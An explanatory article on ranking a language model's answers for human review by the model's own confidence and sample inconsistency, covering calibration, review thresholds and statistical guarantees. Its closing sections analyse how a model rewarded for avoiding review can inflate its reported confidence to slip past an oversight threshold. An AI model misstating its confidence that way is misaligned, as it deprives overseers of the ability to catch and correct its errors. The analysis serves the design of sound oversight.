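# Using a model's own confidence and inconsistency to choose which answers people review

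## How a model's own uncertainty can decide what people check

Language models produce far more answers, summaries, code and data labels than qualified people can read. A bank or an AI laboratory that wants experts to review this work can usually pay them to check only a small share of it. The rest is released without being checked or, if the model is still in training, used unchecked to train it. Someone therefore has to choose which answers the experts see.

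The simplest method is to check answers at random, but checking 20% of them this way finds only about 20% of the errors. Doing better requires some hint about which answers are wrong, and the model that wrote them is an easy source of hints. It can state its confidence in each answer, its software can record how probable each word was when the model produced it, and an operator can ask the same question several times to see whether the answers agree. If wrong answers tend to score worse on any of these measures, the experts should start with the answers that score worst.

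The idea is older than language models. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1957 paper by Chow on character recognition, which assigned one penalty to declining to classify a character and another to classifying it wrongly. Now the answers are free text, and further training can alter the system that produces the uncertainty score. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) call the model that produces the answers the policy, a convenient term for any model under review.

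### Three signals and what they cost

**Stated confidence** is a probability or level of certainty that the model writes out on request. The operator adds a line to the prompt asking how likely the answer is to be correct, from 0 to 100%, and reads the number from the reply. Papers mostly call this "verbalized" confidence, and *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) also counts qualifying phrases such as "probably". The method takes a few extra words and works in any chat window, but the scores are coarse. In the experiments of *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023), GPT-4 gave exactly 0.9 on half of the examples, so those answers could not be ranked against each other by score.

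**Token probability** is the probability a model gives a token (a word or a piece of one). The model writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary before the software picks one. If the three tokens in an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. Products shrink as answers get longer, so people usually average the logarithms instead and convert the result back to a probability, here 0.71 per token. OpenAI's guide to token probabilities uses perplexity, which is one divided by that average, or about 1.4. In *Confidently Wrong*, a study of three small open models answering numerical questions about company filings, Wang (2026) computed an average over the whole response, an average over the final answer only, and the lowest value in the final answer. All three need almost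 no extra computation, since the model has already computed the token probabilities.

These numbers measure how likely a particular wording is, so a model that is certain a contract ends on 30 June may still split its probability between "30 June", "June 30" and "the end of June". When a model reasons at length before answering, the probability of its final answer is also calculated given the reasoning before it. That probability can be close to 1 even if another run would have reached a different answer.

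Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the wording problem with a measure called P(True). They sampled an answer from the model, showed the model the question again with that answer marked as a proposal, and asked whether the proposal was true or false, with the two verdicts as lettered options. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the letter for "True". Wang's version instead adds up the probabilities of the various spellings of "True" and divides by the total for all spellings of "True" and "False". This takes one more pass over the question, any source documents and the answer. Kadavath and colleagues also found that it was harder for a model to judge its own answers than options written by people, and that without worked examples in the prompt the scores were mostly near 50%. Showing the model five of its own attempts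 before asking about one of them helped a lot on short answers and less on code and mathematics.

**Sample inconsistency** is the degree to which repeated answers to one question disagree. Wang ran each question eight more times with random sampling switched on and recorded the share of the eight that matched the original answer. Numbers are easy to match, but free-text answers must first be grouped by meaning, usually by a second model, and the entropy of the groups is called semantic entropy. Suppose five of eight samples give a contract's end date as 30 June, in varying words, two give 31 July and one gives 1 August. The shares are 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8, and the entropy (minus the sum of each share times its natural logarithm) is 0.90. It would be 0 if all eight agreed and 2.08 if all eight differed.

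This signal takes a lot of computation, because 1,000 questions need 8,000 additional answers. It also can't distinguish right answers from self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that the model repeats on every sample.

| Signal | How to get it | Extra cost per answer | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask for a number | A few words, or one short call | Any chat interface |
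| Token probability | Read the probabilities of the words produced | None | An interface that returns log-probabilities |
| P(True) | Ask "true or false?" and read the probability of "True" | One pass over question, context and answer | An interface that returns log-probabilities |
| Sample inconsistency | Ask again and compare | Eight answers, in Wang's set-up | Any interface that allows repeated calls |

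The last column matters more than it used to. An organisation that runs an open model on its own machines can get all of these signals, but one that uses a company's interface gets only what the company returns, which is patchy for newer models. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that log-probabilities worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but no longer worked with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return them, by design. *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, Anthropic's documentation for a layer that lets developers call Claude with OpenAI's software, lists the log-probability setting as ignored and limits each call to one answer, so eight samples take eight calls. In mid-2025, Microsoft's documentation listed log-probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models, along with temperature, the setting that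 controls how much repeated answers vary.

OpenAI's position on log-probabilities is unclear from outside the company. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on its developer forum, includes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, but also users' tests in which GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 returned them. The calls that users posted in full had reasoning switched off.

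Wang recommends relying on token probabilities and P(True) for models behind a third-party interface. As Wang defines them, both require a model that returns probabilities. Without those, the remaining options are stated confidence, repeated sampling, and having an open model score the closed model's answers. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* took the last approach and found that confidence scores transferred between models, even when the scoring model was much weaker.

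### Two rules for sending answers to people

Once each answer has a score, a rule is needed to choose which answers people review. A **review threshold** is a fixed score, such as 0.8, below which every answer goes to a person. A **review budget** is a fixed number of reviews, such as 200, which go to the lowest-scoring answers in a batch while the others are released.

People can review every answer that scores below a threshold, or a fixed budget of answers, such as the 200 with the lowest scores. The two rules pick the same answers when the threshold is just above the 200th-lowest score. If the questions get harder and scores fall, a threshold sends more answers to review, which may be more than the staff can handle. A budget keeps the workload steady but lets more errors through. A threshold can be applied to each answer as it arrives, while a budget requires either a batch to rank or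 a cutoff estimated from last week's scores. Where to set a threshold depends on how the harm from a missed error compares with the effort of a review.

Studies have both ranked answers by confidence and applied a confidence threshold. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson study social media monitoring during disasters, where the disaster manager receives a "check set" of the tweets the model is least confident about. Kadavath and colleagues used a threshold when they compared accuracy over all answers with accuracy among answers whose P(True) exceeded 0.5. People can also review only part of an answer. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) splits the assessment of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as novelty or the rigour of the evidence, and directs the human reviewer to the aspects the AI remains least certain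 about.

Both rules also apply to training data, but the consequences differ. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs and the training process rewards the ones they prefer. If expert judgments are scarce, a trigger can select which outputs experts review, while the rest get a cheaper label, perhaps from another model. An error that the trigger misses doesn't reach a customer immediately, but if it is rewarded, the policy becomes more likely to produce it again.

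Labelling pipelines have the same structure. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling e-commerce data, in which a router sent each of 1,405 test items to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a person. People got 21.7% of the items. The fast model would have been right on only 39.7% of those, compared with 76.7% of the items the router gave it. Neither model was right on about half of the items sent to people. Even if the router had picked the correct model whenever either was right, the two models would have reached only 79.1% accuracy overall, so the remaining fifth of the items needed a person or a better model.

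Under either rule, reviewing only the lowest-scoring answers means the overseer never checks the confident ones. Accuracy computed from the reviewed answers will underestimate accuracy across all answers, and faults among the high-scoring answers will go unnoticed. Reserving a few reviews for randomly chosen answers addresses both problems.

### Ranking well and being calibrated

How good is a signal? People mean two different things by this, and the two triggers depend on them differently.

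**Discrimination** is how well the signal ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

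**Calibration** is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the mismatch in one number. Kadavath and colleagues computed it by sorting predictions by confidence into ten groups of equal size, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the ten gaps. A group with average confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.72 has a gap of 0.18.

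Calibration and AUROC can change separately. When Kadavath and colleagues put more worked examples into the P(True) prompt, calibration improved and AUROC changed little. The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

A review trigger should also be judged by the answers it doesn't flag. **Coverage** is the share of answers accepted without review, and **selective risk** is the error rate among those accepted. Plotting selective risk against coverage as the cutoff loosens gives a curve. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives an example with 100 answers, 62 of them correct. Its classifier combines seven signals that take little compute, such as agreement among samples and answer length, into one confidence score. Accepting the 50 highest-scoring answers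 gives an error rate of 6%. The rate rises to 29% for the top 75 and 38% for all 100.

The AUROC there was 0.833, but the ranking was poor among the least confident answers, which a reviewer would check first. The counts imply that the 25 least confident answers contained 16 errors and the next 25 contained 19. With 25 answers in each group, that difference may well be noise. Still, a team that can review only 25 answers depends only on the bottom of the ranking, and AUROC averages over all of it.

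### A thousand answers, two hundred of them wrong

Suppose a policy has produced 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and the experts have time to review 200. Suppose too that a reviewer always recognises a wrong answer.

If the experts choose answers at random, they find about 40 errors. That leaves about 160 wrong answers among the 800 they did not check, so the error rate in that group is still about 20%.

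Now suppose the experts review the 200 answers that a signal scores lowest, and 110 of them are wrong. The 800 accepted answers then contain 90 errors, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is 90/800, or 11.25%. Nearly half of the experts' reviews (90 of 200) still confirm correct answers. A signal that only separated these 200 answers from the rest, without ranking the answers within each group, would have an AUROC of about 0.72.

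| Choice of 200 answers to review | Errors found | Errors among the 800 accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| Lowest 200 scores | 110 | 90 | 11.25% |
| A perfect signal | 200 | 0 | 0% |

Real signals can be weaker than this one. Wang ran the same calculation for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, which got about 30% of its questions on company filings wrong. Sending the 20% of answers with the lowest P(True) to review caught 37% of the errors. For 1,000 answers, that means catching about 111 of 301 errors and leaving an error rate of about 24% among the accepted answers. Wang caught 45% of the errors by ranking answers with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, but a probe needs the model's weights and a set of graded answers.

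Reviewers may also be unable to fix some of the errors they find. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 720 answers, half of them wrong, and compared two ways of choosing 144 to review. One ranked answers by their estimated risk of being wrong. The other multiplied that risk by how fixable and how serious that type of error usually is. Almost all the answers chosen by either method were wrong, so each left about 60% of the errors unreviewed, the minimum possible with 144 reviews. But the available evidence was enough to correct about 43 of the errors chosen by risk alone, compared with about 102 of those chosen by the other method.

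The size of that gap is partly a result of the study's design. Park and colleagues planted the errors, set the values for fixability by hand and used no human reviewers. When they shifted those values at random by up to 0.3, the advantage disappeared in about one case in six. The distinction itself still seems sound, because a reviewer who learns that an answer is suspicious but cannot find the right one has used up review time and may only be able to withhold the answer.

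Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each of the 1,000 answers and is right 80% of the time. Its calibration is perfect and its ECE is zero, but its scores can't help choose which answers to review. They all tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, and a budget rule has to choose at random and finds about 40 errors. A threshold of 0.8 sends either every answer or none to review, depending on whether the rule is "below 0.8" or "0.8 and below". The model's Brier score is 0.16, close to the 0.147 of the informative classifier in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*. But that classifier faced a harder set, on which the equivalent constant forecast of 62% scores 0.236. A Brier score is only meaningful when compared with that of a constant forecast on the same answers.

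The opposite failure is a signal that ranks answers well but has the wrong scale. Suppose the useful signal from before is well calibrated, with the lowest 200 scores below 0.8 and the other 800 above it. A budget of 200 and a threshold of 0.8 then select the same answers and catch the same 110 errors. Now suppose every score is divided by ten and added to 0.9, so that 0.3 becomes 0.93 and 0.9 becomes 0.99. The order is the same, so the budget rule still selects the same 200 answers and catches 110 errors, and AUROC and the risk-coverage curve don't change. But every score is now above 0.8, so the threshold rule selects no answers for review and misses all 200 errors. Average confidence is now 98%, and ECE has risen from zero to 0.18.

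This is why Estienne and colleagues see a major flaw in measuring quality by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which gives the squeezed signal and the original the same score. They are right for an overseer who uses a threshold, and an empty queue is a particularly bad failure because it looks as if no answers need checking. The objection has much less force for an overseer with a fixed review budget, who uses only the order of the scores. The threshold can also be fixed, since moving it from 0.8 to 0.98 restores the original queue. But to know that it needs moving, the overseer needs a sample of answers that experts have judged, and a new sample whenever further training shifts the scores.

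## What theory says a confidence threshold can guarantee

A team can calculate the best review threshold if it knows what a review costs and what a released error costs. Suppose a review costs $5, a wrong answer costs $100 once it reaches a customer, and the reviewer corrects every wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, releasing its answer costs $100 × (1 − p) on average, while reviewing it always costs $5. At p = 0.90, releasing costs $10, so review is cheaper. At p = 0.98, releasing costs $2, so release is cheaper. The two options cost the same at p = 0.95. In general, people should review an answer when the model's confidence is below 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost).

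This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the form now usual in machine learning, which sets the cost of an error at 1 and rejects a prediction when the probability of the most likely label is at most 1 − c, where c is the cost of rejecting. Chow also found that one can calculate the error rate from the share of items rejected at each threshold. If the probabilities are exact, one can therefore estimate the number of errors among accepted answers without labeling any of them. For example, if 800 accepted answers have an average confidence of 0.95, about 40 of them are wrong.

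### Fallible reviewers and inexact scores

Reviewers sometimes miss errors, so let h be the probability that an answer is right after review. Reviewing then costs $5 plus $100 × (1 − h) on average, and setting this equal to the expected cost of releasing the answer gives a threshold of h minus the cost ratio. If the reviewer is right 97% of the time, a review costs $8 on average, and the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.92. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives the same condition for passing a question from one model to another, which is worthwhile when the expected reduction in error exceeds the cost of calling the second model.

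Review cost and reviewer error affect the threshold in the same way. If a wrong answer costs $100, a perfect reviewer who charges $5 per answer and a free reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time give the same threshold. This is why *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) treats Chow's fixed cost as a stand-in for an expert of known accuracy.

A single value of h can give the wrong threshold, though. A reviewer who is right on 97% of all answers may be right on only 80% of the ones the model finds hard, and the threshold for those is 0.75. An answer with a confidence of 0.78 would be cheaper to release ($22) than to review ($25). *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) lets the expert's reliability depend on the question and the time, so the threshold changes as the expert tires or improves.

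Like any fixed threshold, Chow's rule also needs calibrated scores. If a model reports 0.96 on answers that are right 85% of the time, the rule releases them at an expected cost of $15 each, when reviewing them would have cost $5 each. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) therefore considers the rule inappropriate for confidence scores that are estimated from data and so inexact, and every signal a language model gives is of this kind.

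Calibration on average is not enough either. Suppose half of a model's questions are lookups and half are calculations. It reports 0.96 confidence on all of them, but gets 99% of the lookups and 93% of the calculations right. Its scores are calibrated over the whole set, and a threshold of 0.95 releases every answer, even though releasing a calculation costs $7 on average and reviewing it costs $5. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data.

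The costs are often harder to estimate than the probabilities, and the threshold depends on both. If a review costs $5, the threshold is 0.75 when an error costs $20 and 0.995 when an error costs $1,000. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use the cost of disengaging a car's autopilot as an example of one that is hard to set. They instead choose an acceptable error rate and accept as many answers as possible within it.

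Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the same kind of policy is optimal for three goals: minimising total cost, accepting as many answers as possible under a target error rate, and making as few errors as possible at a fixed coverage. The policy accepts an answer when its probability of error is below a cutoff and rejects it when the probability is above, with a random choice for ties if necessary. Any score that ranks answers correctly by probability of error is enough to build this policy, but people need some answers they have already graded to find the cutoff.

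### Bounding the error rate from graded answers

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method starts with a trained classifier, a confidence score, a set of labelled examples and a target error rate. It sorts the examples by confidence and tries a cutoff in the middle. It counts how many examples the cutoff accepts and how many of those the classifier gets wrong, then uses these counts to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate for accepted answers. If the bound is below the target, the method tries a looser cutoff. Otherwise, it tries a stricter one.

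If n accepted answers contain k errors, the bound is the error rate b at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors is exactly δ, where δ is the risk of a false claim that the team will tolerate. If the true error rate were higher than b, a count this low would be even less likely. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. To claim an error rate under 1% with 95% certainty, a team therefore needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes at least 299 accepted answers with no errors.

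Each error the graders find pushes the number up.

| Errors found among accepted answers | Accepted answers needed to claim under 5% | Accepted answers needed to claim under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

These figures assume one cutoff chosen before anyone looks at the labels. A team that tries several cutoffs and keeps the best is more likely to pick one that did well by luck, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide δ by the number of steps in the search. With 1,000 labelled answers, the search has ten steps, and the guarantee then requires 528 accepted answers with no errors instead of 299. The model's true error rate also has to be well below the target to make an error-free sample likely. If the true rate on accepted answers is 0.5%, half the target, the chance that 299 of them contain no errors is only about 22%.

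Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image classifiers, using the network's highest output probability as the score and a δ of 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the network classified about 93.5% of the images correctly. With a 1% error target, the method kept 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On CIFAR-100, a harder task with a hundred categories, the method kept only 21% of the images even with a 2% target. The observed error rates stayed below their bounds in both cases.

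### Two versions for language models

CIC and COIN, both published in 2026, apply the same idea to question answering. Dong and Shinnou introduce CIC in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. The operator runs a fixed model on questions with known answers, records an uncertainty score for each reply, and marks the reply right or wrong. For each candidate cutoff, the operator counts the accepted replies and their errors and uses these counts to compute an upper bound. CIC then uses the loosest cutoff whose bound is within the target. If no cutoff passes, it reports that the target is unattainable.

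Dong and Shinnou offer two bounds on the error rate. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the exact binomial bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv used. The Hoeffding bound adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed error rate, which is easier to calculate but looser. For example, 90 errors in 800 accepted answers is an observed rate of 11.25%. At 95% certainty (δ = 0.05), the exact bound is about 13% and Hoeffding's is about 15.6%, so only the exact bound would meet a 15% target.

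Dong and Shinnou tested CIC on seven open models, using semantic entropy over ten samples as the score, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of each benchmark into labelled and test questions. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, with a 10% target and the exact bound, Qwen2.5-14B answered 86.5% of the questions and got 9.2% of those wrong. Vicuna-13B answered 13.2%. When the models answered every question, Vicuna got 34.7% wrong and Qwen got 16.8% wrong.

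Dong and Shinnou's proof doesn't quite cover the procedure they ran. The proof fixes a list of K cutoffs before anyone sees the labels and tests each at δ/K, whereas the published algorithm tests every score in the labelled set as a cutoff at the full δ. They justify this by fixed-sequence testing, which tries cutoffs in a set order without a correction. But fixed-sequence testing has to stop at the first failure, and their algorithm continues and keeps the last cutoff that passes. The average test error rates mostly stayed under the targets, so the gap may matter little on these benchmarks, but a team that wants the theorem's guarantee would need the fixed-list version.

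*COIN*, by Wang, Duan and colleagues, follows the same stages: estimate the error rate on labelled questions, bound it, and choose the cutoff. Its selection rule is stricter than CIC's, since it accepts a cutoff only if every stricter cutoff also passes. Taken literally, that rule can never accept a cutoff, because the strictest cutoffs accept too few answers to pass. If a cutoff accepts only one answer and that answer is correct, the upper bound on its error rate is still 95%. Getting the bound under 15% takes 19 accepted answers, all of them correct. Any working version therefore has to start the scan at a looser cutoff.

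In tests on five language models, COIN kept the average error rate among accepted answers below the target. It also retained more correct answers than conformal alignment, an earlier method that trains a predictor of correctness and compares each new answer with the whole labelled set. With Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA and a 15% target, COIN retained 85% of the correct answers, 36 percentage points more than conformal alignment. The target was not demanding, since the model was wrong on only about 16.5% of the questions before any filtering. When Wang and colleagues cut the labelled share from half the data to a tenth, the error rate at the same target fell from 14.2% to 13.1%, as expected, because fewer labels give looser bounds and therefore a more cautious threshold.

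In one of their comparisons, the Hoeffding version often retained more correct answers on CommonsenseQA than the exact version, even though its looser bound can only lead to an equal or stricter cutoff. This must be due to the scoring, which gave zero to any trial whose test error rate exceeded the target. The exact version's error rate runs closer to the target and so exceeds it more often.

### A robot that asks for help

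Conformal prediction instead returns a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has more than one answer, the system can ask a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this method in KnowNo, a system in which a language model plans a robot's actions.

The model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, for an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic and a metal bowl are on the counter. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here", asks the model to choose, and reads the token probability of each letter. This avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend on sentence length.

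Ren and colleagues set the threshold using labelled scenarios, 400 in their experiments. They scored each scenario as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. For a target of 85%, the basic method sorts these scores from low to high and takes the 341st, which is 85% of 401, rounded up. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.35 and the other options almost nothing. The robot keeps both bowls, so it asks for help. If the plastic bowl got 0.9, the robot would keep only that option and go ahead.

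This basic guarantee is an average over both the labelled scenarios and new ones, so a team that drew an unlucky labelled set could still miss the target. Ren and colleagues tightened the threshold so that, with 99% probability over the draw of the labelled set, it would meet the target on new scenarios. For tasks with several steps, they scored each labelled task by the model's lowest confidence in a correct step, because one wrong step can make the whole task fail.

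In one task, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. Its plans succeeded in 76% of trials. It completed the task in 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials.

Guarantees for a single answer are harder to get by this route. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, explain why conformal risk control, a generalisation of conformal prediction to other kinds of loss, does not directly apply. For a target error rate of 15%, they count each accepted wrong answer as +0.85 and each accepted right one as −0.15, so the target is met when the average is zero or less. Tightening the cutoff lowers the total when it excludes a wrong answer but raises it when it excludes a right one.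 The finite-sample theorem requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the cutoff tightens, so Lin and Dong claim control only in the limit of a large labelled set. In their tests at that target, the method kept 46.2% of answers on CoQA, a benchmark of conversational questions, and 14.3% of those were wrong. On the medical benchmark MedMCQA, it kept 58.7%, of which 13.8% were wrong.

### How much the guarantees are worth

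All of these methods can keep their guarantees even when the confidence signal is useless. If 20% of answers are wrong and the scores are random, no cutoff meets a 5% error target, so every answer goes to people and the guarantee holds only because no answers are accepted. KnowNo had a milder version of this problem in a kitchen task with an 85% target. GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, met the target but needed help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

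The guarantee holds however well a signal ranks answers, so a better signal is one that lets more answers through. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou found that LLaMA-3.1-8B was wrong on 11.5% of questions and Vicuna-13B on 11.6%. At a 5% target, CIC accepted 71.6% of LLaMA's answers and 56.7% of Vicuna's. Because the base error rates were so close, the difference must come mostly from how well semantic entropy ranked each model's answers.

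A certified cutoff also deserves less than 95% confidence when most attempts at certification fail. On CommonsenseQA with a 5% target, CIC found no cutoff for Vicuna-13B in 86 of the 100 splits. In the other 14, the error rate among accepted test answers averaged 5.5%. The theorem allows this because it counts a refusal to certify as a success, and a disproportionate share of the cutoffs that barely pass do so by luck.

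The bound is also an average over all accepted answers. If 5% of them concern tax and 10% of those are wrong, the overall error rate can still be 1%, provided only about 0.5% of the rest are wrong. A client who asks only about tax would then get ten times the overall error rate. The bound also depends on what the graders count as wrong. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou accepted a reply as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference answer reached 0.6, while COIN's default was 0.7, so a reply that names the wrong year can still count as correct if the rest of it is similar enough.

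These guarantees all depend on future questions coming from the same source as the labelled ones, and that assumption fails if the questions get harder. The labels must also cover the answers that the threshold would release, which routine review never checks. To make the 1% claim, a team must review at least 299 answers it would otherwise have released, which is more than the total of 200 reviews in the earlier example.

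CIC's proof requires the model to stay fixed between labelling and use, so a policy in training needs a fresh set of labels after each update. The proofs also assume that the threshold cannot affect the score, but a model rewarded for avoiding review may learn to score above the threshold.

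## What theory says about the incentive to report confidence truthfully

Whether a model learns to score above a review threshold depends on how the reward for avoiding review compares with the penalty for misstating its confidence. Statisticians and economists have long studied the same problem in human forecasters, starting with forecasters who are rewarded only for accuracy.

### Scoring rules that reward the truth

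A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on the probability it reported and what then happened. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes the aim as choosing a rule under which an advisor, human or not, gets the highest average score by reporting the true probability. A rule is strictly proper if every other report gets a lower average score.

Some sensible-looking scoring rules encourage a model to misreport its confidence. For example, a rule might give a model r points when its answer is right and 1 − r points when it is wrong, where r is its stated confidence. A model with a 70% chance of being right averages 0.58 points if it states 0.7, but 0.70 points if it states 1. Under this rule, a model gets its highest average score by claiming certainty whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

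The Brier score doesn't have this problem. If a model reports confidence r, its penalty is (1 − r)² for a right answer and r² for a wrong one. A model with probability p of being right therefore has an average penalty of p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which equals p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The report doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (r − p)² is zero only when r = p, so the average penalty is lowest when the model reports p. With a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

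The extra penalty is the square of the exaggeration, so overstating confidence by 0.1 adds only 0.01, and overstating it by 0.3 adds 0.09. A modest reward from another source can therefore outweigh the penalty for a large misstatement.

A truthful report can still be inaccurate if the belief behind it is wrong. A forecaster who sincerely gives 90% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time is honest but badly calibrated. Training on the Brier score should also reduce this error, because the penalty depends on actual outcomes and is lowest on average when the reported confidence equals the real success rate.

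Lovén (2026) proves in *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* that, under one family of strictly proper scoring rules, every agent does best by reporting honestly, and the overseer doesn't need to estimate how well informed the agent is. The proof assumes that agents care only about their score, and Lovén notes that other incentives can break the result.

### When avoiding review is worth something

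In earlier work, Boutilier studied an expert who earns a proper score for a report and also benefits from the decision it triggers. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, apply this idea to the oversight of AI agents. An agent wants to take an action and privately knows its chance p of success. It reports a confidence r, which the overseer uses to decide whether the agent may act without review. The agent loses Brier points for inaccuracy and gains a prize if it is approved. Only the ratio of the prize to the weight on accuracy matters, so we can express the prize in Brier points.

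For the overseer, approving has a higher expected value than withholding approval when the probability of success is above a break-even point. Lovén and Tarkoma give this point as (W − F) ÷ (S − F), where W is the value of withholding approval, F the value of a failure and S the value of a success. With the $5 review and $100 error from the previous section, that gives (−5 + 100) ÷ (0 + 100) = 0.95, the same as Chow's threshold.

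In the running example, the break-even probability is 0.4 and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent. The obvious policy of approving every report of at least 0.4 rewards exaggeration. An agent with a true chance of 0.2 loses 0.2² = 0.04 by reporting 0.4 but gains 0.09 from approval. Exaggerating is worthwhile for agents up to 0.3 below the threshold, because 0.3² = 0.09, so the policy approves every agent whose true chance is at least 0.1.

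Now the overseer raises the bar to 0.7. An agent with a true chance of exactly 0.4 would have to overstate it by 0.3 to get approval, and would lose as much by doing so as approval is worth. Agents below 0.4 would lose more than they gain by exaggerating, so they report honestly and don't get approval. Agents between 0.4 and 0.7 gain by reporting 0.7, and agents above 0.7 can get approval by telling the truth.

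| True chance | Report if the bar is 0.4 | Approval? | Report if the bar is 0.7 | Approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | No | 0.05 | No |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Yes, wrongly | 0.20 | No |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | Yes, wrongly | 0.35 | No |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.70 | Yes |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | Yes | 0.70 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.80 | Yes |

If true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an overseer who sets the bar at 0.4 wrongly approves 30% of all requests, and the losses on them cancel a quarter of the gains from approving the good ones. With the bar at 0.7, the overseer makes no mistakes. Lovén and Tarkoma call this bar the reserve and prove that it doesn't depend on how the true chances are distributed. An overseer who knows the prize can therefore set the reserve without knowing how good the agent is.

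The reports themselves get much worse, though. If the agents' chances of success are evenly spread, those that report 0.7 succeed only 55% of the time on average. Because they all report the same number, an overseer with a small review budget can't tell whose chance is nearest 0.4.

### Why a rule that sorts well makes reports dishonest

An agent that overstates its confidence by 0.01 loses 0.0001 Brier points. If that also raises its chance of approval by one percentage point, it gains 0.0009. So whenever reporting higher confidence raises the chance of approval, an agent benefits from exaggerating slightly. The only approval rule that gives every agent an incentive to report truthfully is one that approves all reports with the same probability, so it can't use confidence to sort answers.

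Some distortions are easy to undo. If the overseer approves each request with a probability equal to the reported confidence, almost every agent in the example overstates by exactly 0.045, and the overseer can subtract it. But this rule approves an agent with a true chance of 0.2 about a quarter of the time and turns away one with a chance of 0.8 about 15% of the time. The overseer wants to approve every agent above 0.4 and none below it, and Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no straight-line rule can be best. Under any rule that sorts agents perfectly, all those between 0.4 and 0.7 give the same report, so the overseer can't recover their true beliefs.

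A more gradual rule has the same problem. In the example, the chance of approval could rise steadily from zero at a report of 0.55 to certainty at 0.7. This rule sorts as well as a sudden cutoff, but agents still bunch at 0.7.

The result assumes that the overseer knows the size of the prize and that the agent exploits it fully. If the prize is 0.16, a bar at 0.7 lets in agents whose true chance of being correct is as low as 0.3. If it is 0.04, agents between 0.4 and 0.5 report honestly and go to review unnecessarily. A model that has not learned to exaggerate would get approval only above 0.7, so the right bar for it is 0.4. During training, the right bar would move from 0.4 towards 0.7 as the policy learned to exaggerate, and the overseer would have to track it with graded answers. The number of graded answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the exaggeration, so detecting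 an exaggeration of 0.03 takes about 100 times as many as detecting one of 0.3.

Lovén and Tarkoma also consider a single interaction, with one reported confidence number and a yes-or-no outcome. Repeated interactions could restore some honesty if the overseer can credibly threaten to withdraw approval, but the paper leaves that case open.

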